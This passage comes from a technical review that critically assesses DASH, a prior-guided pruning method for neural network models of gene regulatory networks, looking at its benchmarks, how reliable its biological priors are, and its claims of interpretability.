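The result for prior-only pruning calls for similar caution. It scored 79.2% on the yeast binding data, about 10 points more than the 69% that Glass and colleagues found for their motif map. Its pruning scores contain no expression data, so the extra points probably come from other sources, such as the protein interactions in C, a different set of genes, a different version of the map or a more generous way of counting pairs.

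Glass and colleagues measured more directly what expression data can add to a yeast motif map. Their method, PANDA, combines the map with protein interactions and gene expression by looking for agreement among the three. It raised the AUC from 0.687 to 0.725. When they shuffled the gene labels in the expression data, which destroyed any useful information in it, the AUC still reached 0.712. So about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the expression data. Most of the improvement came from demoting wrong links in the map rather than finding missing ones.

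Expression data can still be useful without a prior, however. In the PHOENIX paper, Hossain and colleagues used the yeast binding data to compare four other methods, none of which used prior knowledge. On all 3,551 genes, the methods' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.54, close to chance. On the 500 most variable genes, two of them reached 0.69 and 0.68. The data seem to contain some information about links between genes that change a lot, but this information is hard to detect when thousands of genes that hardly change are included.

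### Bone marrow

The bone marrow study follows stem cells as they turn into different kinds of blood cell. Hossain and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three lines of development and focused on the one that leads to red blood cells. They used one batch of cells for training, one for validation and three for testing. The paper gives the validation batch and one of the test batches the same label. This is probably a slip, since it leaves one of the five batches unnamed. If it isn't, the test set includes data that helped to choose λ.

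Without a reference network, Hossain and colleagues compared how many genes each gene affects on average.

| Method | Sparsity | Genes affected per gene (of 529) | Prediction error (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 95.95% | 54 | 2.12 |
| SparseFlow | 94.44% | 123 | 2.12 |
| PINN+MP | 92.00% | 218 | 2.14 |
| Prior-only pruning | 87.09% | 319 | 2.14 |
| DST | 90.54% | 328 | 2.23 |
| IMP | 73.00% | 404 | 2.26 |
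| PathReg | 13.94% | 522 | 2.12 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | 0.25% | 529 | 2.12 |

DASH, with λ at 0.80 in both layers, produced the sparsest network and predicted as well as the unpruned model. With an ordinary two-layer network instead of PHOENIX, DASH reached 84% sparsity, again with almost no loss in predictive performance.

Hossain and colleagues argue that the sparser network should be closer to the biology, because real regulatory networks are sparse. This is reasonable, but the same argument applies to any sparse network, including one with the wrong links. As in breast cancer, the prediction errors can't distinguish between the candidate networks. Four networks in the table have an error of 2.12, although the number of affected genes per gene ranges from 54 to all 529.

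### Pathways

Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the genes that matter most in each model belong to pathways relevant to the tissue. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start the trained model from 200 random states, then change one gene's starting activity and run it again from each. The gene's influence score is the average change in the predicted activity of all the other genes.
2. Add up the influence scores of all the genes in a pathway.
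3. Shuffle the influence scores among the genes 1,000 times and recalculate the pathway's total each time.
4. Express the real total as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average shuffled total, and test whether it is higher than chance would produce.

In breast cancer, the models pruned with the prior picked out pathways for the activity of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, and for cell death controlled by the FOXO family, while models pruned without it did not. The models pruned with the prior also highlighted signalling by heme, the iron-containing molecule in red blood cells, which earlier studies had linked to breast cancer. Hossain and colleagues listed the strongest regulators in the model, including PBX1 and FOXM1, and suggested that existing compounds acting on them could lead to a new treatment.

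These pathways are plausible, but finding them is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the patient data. TP53 and the FOXO proteins are transcription factors. The prior gives outgoing links only to transcription factors, so in a network pruned to match it, changing a transcription factor's activity affects many genes, while changing most other genes affects few or none. Pathways that contain many transcription factors will therefore score highly in any tissue.

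In an extreme case, every transcription factor would have an influence of 1 and every other gene an influence of 0. If 14% of genes are factors, a random set of 40 genes will have a total influence of about 6 on average. A pathway of 40 genes that includes 20 factors will have a total of 20, which is more than six standard deviations above that average. This pathway would be highly significant in the test even without any expression data. Shuffling the scores among all genes can't correct for this, because it mixes factors with genes already excluded as regulators by the prior.

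Comparing the methods doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the data in breast cancer either, because Hossain and colleagues credit these findings to the prior-informed methods as a group, which includes prior-only pruning. They take this as evidence that the prior recovers disease signals that pruning otherwise misses. That may be true, but it would mean the signals come from the prior.

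The paper's stronger evidence is the pathways that DASH found and prior-only pruning missed, since both methods had the same prior. In yeast, DASH found more pathways related to the cell cycle, which the experiment was designed to capture. In bone marrow, it found heme signalling and the pathway through which the factor RUNX1 regulates how blood stem cells specialise. Both are directly relevant to making red blood cells. Prior-only pruning and SparseFlow missed these two pathways, so neither the prior nor sparsity alone was enough to find them.

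This is evidence for combining the two, but it has the same weakness as the yeast scores. The bone marrow sparsities correspond to nineteen later cuts for DASH but only eight for prior-only pruning. In the prior-only network, each gene still affects 319 of the 529 genes on average, so the influence of any one factor stands out less. With more cuts, prior-only pruning might have found the same pathways without the learned weights. Heme signalling is expected in developing red blood cells, but it also turned up in the breast cancer models, including those pruned by the prior alone. A pathway that ranks highly in two such different tissues may do so because of factors with many targets in the motif map.

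## How reliable is the prior, and what happens when it is wrong?

In breast cancer, DASH's choice of links came almost entirely from the prior, so those links can only be as reliable as the biological data behind it, which have known faults. Human motif maps agree with binding experiments only a little better than chance, and interaction databases list more links for the proteins that researchers test most often. In a simulation, Hossain and colleagues put 40% of the prior's links in the wrong place. DASH still recovered the network better than methods without a prior, but its prediction error was three times as high as with a perfect prior.

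### Where the links come from

Biologists use imperfect priors because gene activity alone is a poor guide to regulation. In a review of the field, Stock, Losert and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging prior knowledge to infer gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, cite a benchmark in which advanced methods did not consistently beat simple correlation between genes. The usual sources of outside knowledge each record something slightly different from regulation:

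| Source | What a listed link means | Common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Motif map | The factor's DNA pattern occurs near the gene | The factor may never bind there, or may act on other genes without the pattern |
| Protein interaction database | Experiments suggest that two proteins interact | The proteins may not regulate the same genes, and much-tested proteins have more links |
| Literature curation | A publication reported the link | The link may come from another tissue, and links nobody has studied are missing |

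To make a motif map, a program scores how well the DNA near each gene matches each factor's pattern, and researchers choose a score above which a match counts as a link. Lowering this threshold finds more real links but also lets in more false ones. *Using potential master regulator sites and paralogous expansion* found this trade-off when it compared predicted sites for 22 factors with binding data. The predictions were usually most precise among the top-scoring 1% of sites, where up to about 82% were correct for a factor called CTCF.

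Hossain and colleagues built the co-regulation matrix C for breast cancer from STRING, a database that scores the evidence for interactions between proteins. They used only the score for experimental evidence and put a 1 in C for each pair of proteins that scored above 0.6. A pair with a score of 0.59 therefore gets the same 0 as a pair that nobody has tested. STRING also doesn't distinguish between tissues, so two proteins that interact only in liver cells would count as partners in the breast cancer model.

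These sources often disagree. *Benchmark and integration of resources* (Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) collected target genes for 1,541 human transcription factors from literature curation, binding experiments, motif predictions and gene activity data. The four sets of targets overlapped little. The paper then tested how well each set could be used to infer changes in a factor's activity from the activity of its targets. The curated set did best, followed by the set from binding experiments. DASH's P comes from motif predictions, which did less well.

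Curated links are also incomplete, and many rest on a single result. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data* estimates that a curated set of yeast protein interactions missed about 60% of the real ones, even for well-studied proteins. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, only 33% of the curated physical interactions had support from a second publication or experimental method.

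### How often motif maps agree with binding experiments

Sonawane, DeMeo and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing gene regulatory networks using epigenetic data*, built a human motif map of 687 factors and 27,090 genes. The map links a factor to a gene if the factor's pattern occurs within 1,000 DNA letters of where the cell starts reading the gene. They compared the map with ChIP-seq data from six cell lines, using only the factors that the experiments covered. The AUC was about 0.57 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. This is lower than the 0.687 that Glass and colleagues found for yeast, which has a much smaller genome.

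On average, 15.6% of the pairs of factors and genes showed binding in the experiments, while the motif-based networks linked a typical factor to about 6% of genes. As a rough estimate, a yes-or-no map with these proportions and an AUC of 0.585 would contain only about a fifth of the bound pairs, and nearly half of its links would connect pairs with no binding.

An AUC this low also supports the earlier inference that DASH's 95.69% balanced accuracy in breast cancer counts all gene pairs.

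Some links are missing because transcription factors often work in groups. A factor can attach to another protein already on the DNA, so it can regulate a gene that doesn't have the factor's pattern. Many false links arise because most of the DNA in a cell is tightly packed, and a factor may be unable to reach even a site that matches its pattern perfectly.

Hossain and colleagues describe their breast cancer motif map as specific to breast tissue, but it comes from the human reference genome. DNA sequence is largely the same in all tissues, while the parts that are accessible vary, so a sequence match alone can't show whether a site is accessible in breast cells.

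Sonawane and colleagues removed sites in inaccessible DNA, but this improved the AUC only marginally. It also didn't help much in telling cell types apart. The filtered maps predicted which links were specific to either embryonic stem cells or a line of cervical cancer cells with an AUC of just 0.53. The full method, SPIDER, also adjusts each link to fit the rest of the network. This raised that AUC to 0.69, and the AUC for binding in two of the six cell lines to about 0.82. So a prior can be better than a plain motif map, at least for cells with accessibility data.

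The prior's accuracy also varies widely between transcription factors. *Chromatin accessibility differences between alpha, beta, and delta cells* compared motif predictions with binding data from the pancreas and found true-positive rates from 4.71% to 65.10%, depending on the factor. A single accuracy figure for the whole prior is therefore a poor guide to how reliable any one factor's links are.

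High agreement with binding data can also be misleading when binding is common. In *Quantitative Analysis of the Drosophila Segmentation Regulatory Network Using Pattern Generating Potentials*, researchers predicted which factors control which stretches of regulatory DNA in fruit fly embryos. Binding data supported 80 of the 94 predictions they could check. But the data supported 76% of all possible pairs of factor and DNA stretch, so random guesses would have matched about 71 of the 94. The researchers warn that much of this binding may have no regulatory function.

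### More links for much-studied proteins

Researchers test some proteins more often than others, and the proteins they test more often end up with more recorded partners. This is called study bias. Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015), in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*, examined 122,755 human interactions. They found a correlation of 0.52 between a protein's number of recorded partners and the number of studies that had used it as bait, meaning that the experiment looked for that protein's partners. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, found a correlation of 0.57 across 471,693 interactions.

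STRING also tends to list more partners for proteins that appear in more publications. *Positive Selection and Centrality in the Yeast and Fly Protein-Protein Interaction Networks* reports a correlation of 0.553 between the two counts.

Blumenthal and colleagues also showed that study bias can create false hubs, proteins that appear to have very many partners. They simulated experiments on an imaginary cell in which no proteins interact. Each test had a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false positive, and some proteins served as bait far more often than others, as in real research. The simulated database had the same kind of hubs as real databases, although every link in it was false.

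Part of the pattern may be real, because researchers may choose to study proteins that have many partners. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data* found a weak correlation even in systematic yeast screens. More recently, a computational screen in *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions* also predicted more partners for well-studied human proteins, though a prediction program could inherit some bias from the data used to build it.

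Study bias matters particularly for disease models. According to *PhenoRank*, the median disease gene appears in 59 publications, compared with 13 for other genes. Schaefer and colleagues found that cancer proteins had significantly more recorded partners than other proteins. When they compared cancer proteins with others that had been used as bait equally often, the difference in the mean number of partners was no longer significant (p = 0.06), but the difference in medians still was.

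In DASH, this bias enters through C. The prior part of a regulator's first-layer score is a sum with one term for each of its partners in C. If the signs of these terms are random, the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of partners. A regulator with 100 recorded partners would then score about five times as high as one with four, and its connections would be more likely to survive pruning. Using only STRING's experimental evidence doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from which experiments researchers chose to do.

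P is less exposed to study bias because a program can scan the DNA near every gene in the same way. But the program can only look for patterns researchers have already identified, so a factor without a known pattern has no links in the prior.

### Moving links in the prior

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior in their simulation with 350 genes. They moved 20% or 40% of the true network's 590 links to randomly chosen pairs of genes. Each move removes a true link and adds a false one, so the 40% version has 354 true links and 236 false ones. They built C from the same altered table. The gene activity data had no added noise, so any loss of performance should come from the prior.

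| Method | Links moved in the prior | Sparsity | Balanced accuracy | Prediction error (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 0% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 1.9 |
| DASH | 20% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 6.7 |
| DASH | 40% | 85.9% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Prior-only pruning | 0% | 83.5% | 88.0% | 3.6 |
| Prior-only pruning | 20% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 7.6 |
| Prior-only pruning | 40% | 86.8% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | 0% | 11.3% | 60.3% | 2.3 |
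| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | 20% | 12.4% | 60.8% | 3.1 |
| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | 40% | 11.2% | 60.6% | 2.7 |
| SparseFlow | No prior | 95.8% | 72.8% | 2.9 |
| DST | No prior | 94.3% | 72.3% | 4.2 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | No prior | 11.5% | 54.8% | 3.6 |

With 40% of the links moved, DASH still scored 6.7 points higher at recovering links than SparseFlow, the best method without a prior.

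However, we calculate that the altered prior would itself still score about 90% on this measure with 20% of the links moved and about 80% with 40% moved. In both cases, it would correctly leave out more than 99% of the absent links, because 236 false links are few compared with the 121,910 pairs that have no true link. DASH scores lower than the altered prior when 20% of the links are moved and about the same when 40% are moved.

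Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the true links that DASH found and the absent links that it correctly left out. Hossain and colleagues don't report the two separately, so we can't tell whether DASH recovered links missing from the prior. In the 40% test, its balanced accuracy was 79.5%. If DASH left out 99% of the absent links, it found 60% of the true ones, which it could have done by keeping the prior's true links and recovering none of the others. If it left out only 90% of the absent links, it found 69% of the true ones, including at least 22% of those missing from the prior. That would be about twice as many as expected by chance from a network that links 10% of pairs.

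The 40% test also compares DASH with prior-only pruning at nearly the same sparsity (85.9% and 86.8%), which the earlier simulations didn't do. DASH recovered links no better than prior-only pruning, but its prediction error was little more than half as large, so using the learned weights seems to have preserved connections useful for prediction. This is only one comparison, and Hossain and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between runs.

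### Did tuning λ protect the predictions?

When 20% of the links were moved, DASH's prediction error rose from 1.9 to 6.7, compared with 3.6 for the unpruned model and 2.9 for SparseFlow. This is surprising because Hossain and colleagues equate SparseFlow with DASH at λ = 0. If the prior makes predictions worse, tuning λ on validation data should move it towards 0 and bring the error close to SparseFlow's.

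Hossain and colleagues may not have retuned λ for the altered priors. They say they generally tune it by cross-validation, but they don't give the values used in this test or mention repeating the search. If they kept the values that worked best with the perfect prior, the test measures what happens when a user trusts a bad prior as much as a good one.

If they did tune λ again, the values they tried may not have been low enough, since the prior can dominate even at a small λ. Or DASH may predict worse than SparseFlow even at λ = 0, because the two methods rank the weights differently. We can't tell from the published results which of these explanations is right, so we can't assume that tuning λ will protect a model from a bad prior.

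The stopping rule may have limited the damage. With 40% of the links moved, DASH's final sparsity corresponds to about seven later cuts, versus thirteen with the perfect prior. Training probably ended sooner because the validation error stopped improving, which left about twice as many connections in place. This could explain why the error was slightly lower at 40% than at 20%, though the difference may be chance.

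PHOENIX with the prior loss term performed much better with the altered priors. Its error was 2.3 with the perfect prior, 3.1 with 20% of the links moved and 2.7 with 40% moved. It used priors altered in the same way, but it doesn't delete connections based on them, so it remained dense.

### Why a missing link can do more harm than a false one

In the example with three regulators, the prior lists the link from regulator 2 to gene X, although the learned weight is only 0.1. If that link is false, DASH can delete it if λ is low enough for the small weight to affect pruning. If λ is higher, the connection survives, but training can still shrink its weight towards zero. The map then contains a false link, but the predictions are hardly less accurate.

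The prior omits the link from regulator 2 to gene Y, which has a weight of 0.7 after training. But DASH makes its largest cut after only 3 or 10 epochs, when this weight may still be small. Suppose all six weights are about equal at that point. With any λ above 0, the three listed links then rank first, and removing half of the connections deletes the link to gene Y. DASH never restores a deleted connection, so later training can't correct the mistake. The deletion can also distort the weights of correlated regulators, as in the hard-mask example.

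A two-layer network is partly protected against this because each regulator can reach a gene through many hidden units. If the first cut removed 70% of the connections in the 350-gene model at random, more than 99% of gene pairs would still be connected by at least one path. A link missing from the prior can therefore survive the first cut if its gene and its regulator both keep some connections.

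The danger is greatest for a gene with no listed regulators. Its row in P contains only zeros, so every connection from a hidden unit to that gene gets a zero for the prior part of its score. If λ₂ is high, DASH will delete these connections among the first, and the gene can lose all its regulators at once. A gene with even one listed regulator is safer because the connections kept for that regulator can also carry the influence of unlisted ones.

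The simulation can't measure the effects of false links and missing true links separately, because each moved link removes a true link and adds a false one. However, the prediction errors suggest that deleting true links causes much of the harm to accuracy. The misplaced links tripled the error of prior-only pruning, from 3.6 to 11.1, but had little effect on PHOENIX with the prior loss term, which kept its connections. Adding false links in one experiment and removing true links in another would test this more directly.

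### Mistakes that cluster

Randomly moved links are also an easier test than the errors in real priors, which are not spread evenly. In the 40% version, the 236 false links start from random genes, so the average gene gains fewer than one. If all 236 started from five well-known transcription factors instead, each factor would gain about 47 false targets and could look like a master regulator in the pruned network. The prior's balanced accuracy would still be about 80%, because the score doesn't depend on which genes the false links start from.

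Missing links can cluster too. If the prior lists no targets for a little-studied regulator, a biologist reading the pruned network may conclude that the regulator does nothing. *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* describes how such gaps can persist, since researchers are more likely to study proteins that others have already studied. Using the pruned network to choose the next experiment could reinforce this bias. Well-connected proteins can also get high importance scores regardless of the training data, as a later section explains.

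Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that "factually wrong priors could steer the solution towards a wrong model". They expect DASH to be most useful in hard sciences, where priors have held up for decades. Many individual regulatory links meet this standard, but a human motif map with an AUC of about 0.6 does not.

### Planting false links in LEMBAS

No one has a complete list of the true links in a real cell, but researchers can add links that are almost certainly false and see what training does with them. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) does this with LEMBAS, a neural network that simulates how signals travel through a cell. Its inputs are molecules that stimulate the cell, and its outputs are the activities of transcription factors. LEMBAS has a hard mask based on known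 signalling interactions.

The researchers added 100 random links to the prior of each model, while preserving the overall pattern of how many links each protein has. They used three datasets:

- The synthetic data came from a LEMBAS model, so the true network was known.
- The low-coverage data came from macrophages, a type of immune cell, under 23 conditions.
- The high-coverage data came from macrophages exposed to 59 stimulating molecules, with and without a bacterial substance that triggers inflammation.

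For each dataset, they tried three strengths of L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so a link keeps a large weight only if it reduces the prediction error. They trained 50 models for each of the nine combinations of dataset and strength, 450 in total.

Their measure, the relative residual area, compares the weights of the planted links with those of the links already in the prior. For each group, they plot the share of weights below each size and measure the area above the curve, which is larger when the weights are larger. They then divide the area for the planted links by the area for the other group. A result of 0 means training reduced the weights of all the planted links to zero, 1 means it left both groups with equally large weights on average, and above 1 means it left the planted links with larger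 weights on average.

If the area covers the full range of weights, it equals the average weight size. For example, if the planted links average 0.02 in size and the listed links average 0.05, the relative residual area is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

The planted links ended up with smaller weights than the listed ones in seven of the nine combinations. The two groups started with similar weights and moved apart during training, so the difference came from learning. Stronger regularisation generally increased the difference. It was largest in the synthetic data, where the listed links were all correct and the model could represent the true system exactly.

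The two failures were on the high-coverage data, at the two weaker levels of regularisation. The middle level gave the best predictions on those data, so someone choosing the level by prediction error would have picked a model that didn't shrink false links more than listed ones. PHOENIX had a similar problem in simulations, where the version with better predictions had a less accurate network.

Nordenstorm and colleagues suggest that LEMBAS is too simple for the real data. It leaves out many cellular processes, so training may compensate by using any available links, including false ones. The comparison on real data is also somewhat unfair to the model, because the prior combines interactions from many cell types and some of the listed links are probably inactive in macrophages. If training shrinks those links too, the average for the listed group falls and the relative residual area rises.

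The relative residual area can be low even when some large weights belong to false links. Suppose that 90 of the 100 planted links shrink to zero and the other ten end up as strong as the average listed link. The relative residual area would be 0.1, which looks excellent despite the ten strong false links. Nordenstorm and colleagues warn against treating the result as direct evidence about individual links. They also point out that a model could score well while shrinking many real links, as long as it shrinks the planted ones even more.

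The measure was checked in two ways. In the synthetic data, models with a lower relative residual area tended to have weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was modest (−0.379). In the real data, links with more supporting publications tended to have larger weights. This is encouraging, but the number of publications also depends on how much researchers have studied a protein.

L2 regularisation shrinks weights without setting them exactly to zero, so someone who wants a sparse map still has to choose a cut-off. Nordenstorm and colleagues looked for a cut-off below which they could safely delete every link, but found none that worked across the datasets and levels of regularisation.

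They conclude that researchers can include uncertain links in the prior, because training can weaken a false link but a hard-masked network can't add a missing one. This advice is riskier with DASH. Listing a doubtful link in P raises its pruning score, so it can survive with a tiny weight, and Hossain and colleagues would count it as a full link in their evaluation. It can also displace a true link that the prior omits, because each pruning step keeps only a fixed number of connections.

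## Is the pruned network easier to interpret?

DASH's networks have far fewer connections than the unpruned ones, but some are still much too large to read. The breast cancer model keeps nearly a million weights, and in the bone marrow model the average gene affects 54 of the 529 genes. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether a biologist can follow such a network or use it to predict the effect of switching off a gene.

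### Four meanings of "interpretable"

A network can be interpretable in at least four ways, and Hossain and colleagues tested the first three:

| Meaning | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| The network has few connections to read | Counted the zero weights and, in bone marrow, the genes that each gene affects |
| Its links match known biology | Compared links with binding data in breast cancer and yeast, and looked for relevant pathways |
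| Its links are true | Compared links with the true network in simulations and, in yeast, with a network based on switching factors on |
| A person can follow how it works, or use it to predict an intervention | Not tested |

A pruned network can do well on one measure of interpretability and badly on another. Deleting 99% of the connections at random leaves few to read, but most of those will be false. A network that copies the motif map matches known biology but also repeats the map's mistakes. Even a complete list of true links may not be enough to predict how a gene responds when two of its regulators change at once.

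Hossain and colleagues write that biologists need to understand "the true biological mechanics", which is closest to the last meaning in the table. They assume a sparse network that agrees with known biology will provide this understanding. That is plausible, but they didn't ask biologists to work with the networks. In the NeurIPS checklist, they marked research with human subjects as not applicable.

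Their pathway analysis did simulate interventions, but they used the results to rank genes and didn't compare the predicted changes with a real experiment.

### How many connections are left

Each of PHOENIX's four weight tables has one entry for every combination of a gene and a hidden unit. The breast cancer model has 11,165 genes and 300 hidden units per branch, so it starts with 4 × 11,165 × 300 weights, or about 13.4 million. If the reported sparsity of 92.71% covers these four tables, about 977,000 weights remain. The same calculation for the other models gives:

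| Model | Hidden units per branch | Weights before pruning | Weights left | Average connections into each hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 11,165 genes | 300 | 13,398,000 | 977,000 | 814 |
| Yeast, 3,551 genes | 120 | 1,704,480 | 48,000 | 100 |
| Simulated, 690 genes | 50 | 138,000 | 8,400 | 42 |
| Bone marrow, 529 genes | 50 | 105,800 | 4,300 | 21 |
| Simulated, 350 genes | 40 | 56,000 | 3,000 | 19 |

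The simulated models are the ones with 5% noise. Each hidden unit has about as many connections going out as coming in, because DASH deletes the same share of connections from every table.

The percentage of weights pruned is a poor guide to how many are left to read. The yeast model is sparser than the 350-gene model (97.2% versus 94.6%), but it has 16 times as many weights left. At ten seconds per weight, reading the breast cancer model would take about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

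In practice, a biologist would look only at the strongest links, as Hossain and colleagues did when they picked the top five regulators in breast cancer. But anyone can rank a dense model's links in the same way. Pruning helps only readers who go far enough down the ranking to reach the weights set to zero, and with 977,000 weights, most will stop long before that.

### Why sparse layers can give a dense map

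Biologists want to know which genes affect which other genes, rather than which genes connect to a particular hidden unit. Each gene-to-gene link is a path through a hidden unit, so a few connections can create many links.

In the 350-gene model, a hidden unit with 19 connections in and 19 out joins 19 × 19 = 361 pairs of genes. The 40 units in one branch have about 1,520 connections in total, but they can join up to 14,440 pairs, or 12% of the 122,500 possible pairs. The two branches together can join up to 24%. The true network has 590 links, or 0.5% of the possible pairs.

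The 12% figure is for units that all have the same number of connections and never join the same pair twice. If the connections were placed at random, some paths would overlap, and about 21% of pairs would have a path through at least one of the branches. An uneven spread of connections could join fewer pairs, since a unit with no outgoing connections joins none. It could also join more. Twenty units with 38 connections in and 38 out can join twice as many pairs as 40 units with 19 each way, using the same number of weights.

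Hossain and colleagues report the actual number of links for bone marrow. DASH's network has about 4,300 weights. If each of the 529 genes affects 54 others on average, the network has about 28,600 gene-to-gene links, more than six for every weight. The next table compares the reported averages with those we would expect if the same share of weights had been deleted at random from each table of weights.

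| Method | Weights left | Genes affected per gene | Expected from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 4,300 | 54 | 80 |
| SparseFlow | 5,900 | 123 | 141 |
| PINN+MP | 8,500 | 218 | 251 |
| DST | 10,000 | 328 | 314 |
| Prior-only pruning | 13,700 | 319 | 430 |
| IMP | 28,600 | 404 | 529 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | 105,500 | 529 | 529 |

Most of the difference between the methods comes from how many weights they kept, rather than which ones. A path survives only if both of its connections do, so in a sparse network, keeping half as many weights leaves only about a quarter as many paths. DASH's map is about a third sparser than random deletion would make it, while the maps from prior-only pruning and IMP are about a quarter sparser. DASH therefore concentrates its connections somewhat, but its advantage on this measure comes mainly from pruning for longer.

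The average of 54 also doesn't show how the links are distributed. If only 100 of the 529 genes kept any outgoing links, those genes would affect about 286 genes each on average. A biologist would interpret that network very differently from one in which every gene affects 54 others.

### Hidden units without names

Someone who wants to know why one gene affects another has to look at the hidden units between them. In the hard-masked networks that Selby and colleagues reviewed, a reader can see from the units' names which gene or process a path goes through. Those names can be misleading, as GONNECT's soft links showed, but they give a biologist something to check.

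PHOENIX's hidden units have no labels. In the breast cancer model, the average unit combines 814 genes and passes the result to another 814. Some units might correspond to real groups of proteins, because C encourages regulators that act together to share a unit, but Hossain and colleagues don't report looking for such groups. A label that fits a unit in one run also might not fit the same unit in the next, because the starting scores are random.

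In yeast, each transcription factor with listed targets could have its own hidden unit in each branch, because each branch has 120 hidden units and there are only 105 such factors. Each unit could then be named after its factor, and the network could represent the prior's links without creating unlisted paths. DASH doesn't encourage this arrangement, because C favours shared units.

Without names, readers have to rely on D, the gene-to-gene table. Hossain and colleagues divide each entry by the total size of the entries in its row, which gives one regulator's share of the influence on that row's gene. The shares can be used to compare the regulators of one gene, but not to tell which genes are strongly regulated. For example, a gene whose two regulators have entries of 0.3 and 0.1 gets shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and so does a gene whose regulators have entries of 0.003 and 0.001.

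D also has a single number for each link, but in the multiplicative branch the effect of one regulator depends on the others. Suppose a gene's rate of change is A × B, where A and B depend on different regulators. Raising A from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the rate when B is 3, but only 0.1 when B is 0.1. The list of links isn't enough to predict what happens after blocking a regulator, so a biologist would have to run the model.

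### Penalising paths instead of weights

In *Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (2022), Aliee, Richter and colleagues studied the difference between weight sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, and feature sparsity, the share of input-output pairs in which the output does not depend on the input. Their models, like PHOENIX, are neural differential equations.

They first trained several models on a simple simulated system, then checked how well each predicted the period after the training data:

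| Method | Weight sparsity | Feature sparsity | Later prediction error (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.1% | 47.9% | 3.2 |
| L0 | 49.6% | 0% | 33 |
| C-NODE | 16.7% | 75.5% | 0.41 |
| PathReg | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.39 |

L0 removed half of the weights, but every output still depended on every input. C-NODE removed only a sixth of the weights but eliminated three-quarters of the dependences between inputs and outputs. C-NODE and PathReg also recovered the true equations with the lowest error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight sparsity, because L0 fitted even the training data badly, with an error about 150 times that of the model without a penalty. A better-tuned L0 model might have done better on all these measures.

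PathReg, which Aliee and colleagues proposed, penalises paths. It gives each weight a random gate between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight by it, so the connection is absent when the gate is exactly 0. During training, the model learns the probability that each gate is open. The probability that a whole path is open is the product of the probabilities along it. If a path's two gates are open with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the path is open with a probability of 0.2. For two layers, the loss is

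loss = prediction error + a · Σ(G₂G₁) + b · Σ(|W₂||W₁|)

G₁ and G₂ are tables of the probabilities that each gate is open, W₁ and W₂ are the weight tables, and Σ sums all the entries of the product. The settings a and b control the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty adds up the probabilities of all the paths and can close paths completely. The second, which comes from C-NODE, shrinks the weights along the paths.

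The path penalty discourages shared hidden units. A unit with 19 connections in and 19 out creates 361 paths, while 19 units with one connection in and one out each create only 19 paths in total. Both arrangements use 38 weights, so L0 penalises them equally if all their gates are open, but the path penalty is 19 times as high for the shared unit.

Aliee and colleagues then tried the methods on recordings of people walking, waving and playing golf. All the penalties helped the models predict movements after the training period. But with L0, each joint's predicted movement still depended on too many other joints, while PathReg and C-NODE mostly linked joints that are connected in the body. Aliee and colleagues conclude that weight sparsity helps a model generalise when data are noisy or irregularly sampled, but doesn't stop it from learning spurious dependences. A model with spurious dependences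 is unsuitable for predicting the effects of interventions, since it may predict that changing an input will have an effect when it won't.

The results on gene activity were less clear. On the same human bone marrow data that Hossain and colleagues later used, both L0 and PathReg removed links between genes that don't directly regulate each other, but C-NODE did not. So weight sparsity can sometimes remove spurious links too.

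PathReg also did much worse when Hossain and colleagues added it to PHOENIX, where it left almost every bone marrow gene linked to almost every other. They used the validation set to choose the strength of PathReg's penalties. If they chose the strength with the lowest prediction error, a sparse map would have had no advantage, because the unpruned model already predicted as well as any other. A stronger penalty might have given a much sparser map while predicting almost as well.

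DASH accounts for whole paths only through the prior, while the learned part of its scores ranks each weight separately. A path penalty applied only to links missing from P would combine the two ideas and target the unwanted paths directly. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Aliee and colleagues tested this.

### Pruning a trained network doesn't make its parts clearer

Well before DASH, researchers had asked whether pruning makes networks easier to interpret, mostly using image classifiers. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning might make a network clearer by removing clutter, force it to mix concepts together, or make no difference.

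They pruned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by 20% per round and looked at 2,048 units in its last group of layers. For each unit, they marked the image regions where it was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. They called a unit interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area.

Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units. The number stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then gradually fell along with the network's accuracy. With 89% of the weights pruned, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept.

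This test covered only single units, so it could have missed a simplification in how units work together. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested for that in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. For each of 100 types of image, such as alligators, Zhang searched for a circuit. A circuit is a small set of the network's internal values that is enough to reproduce its decisions about that type when all the other values are fixed at their averages.

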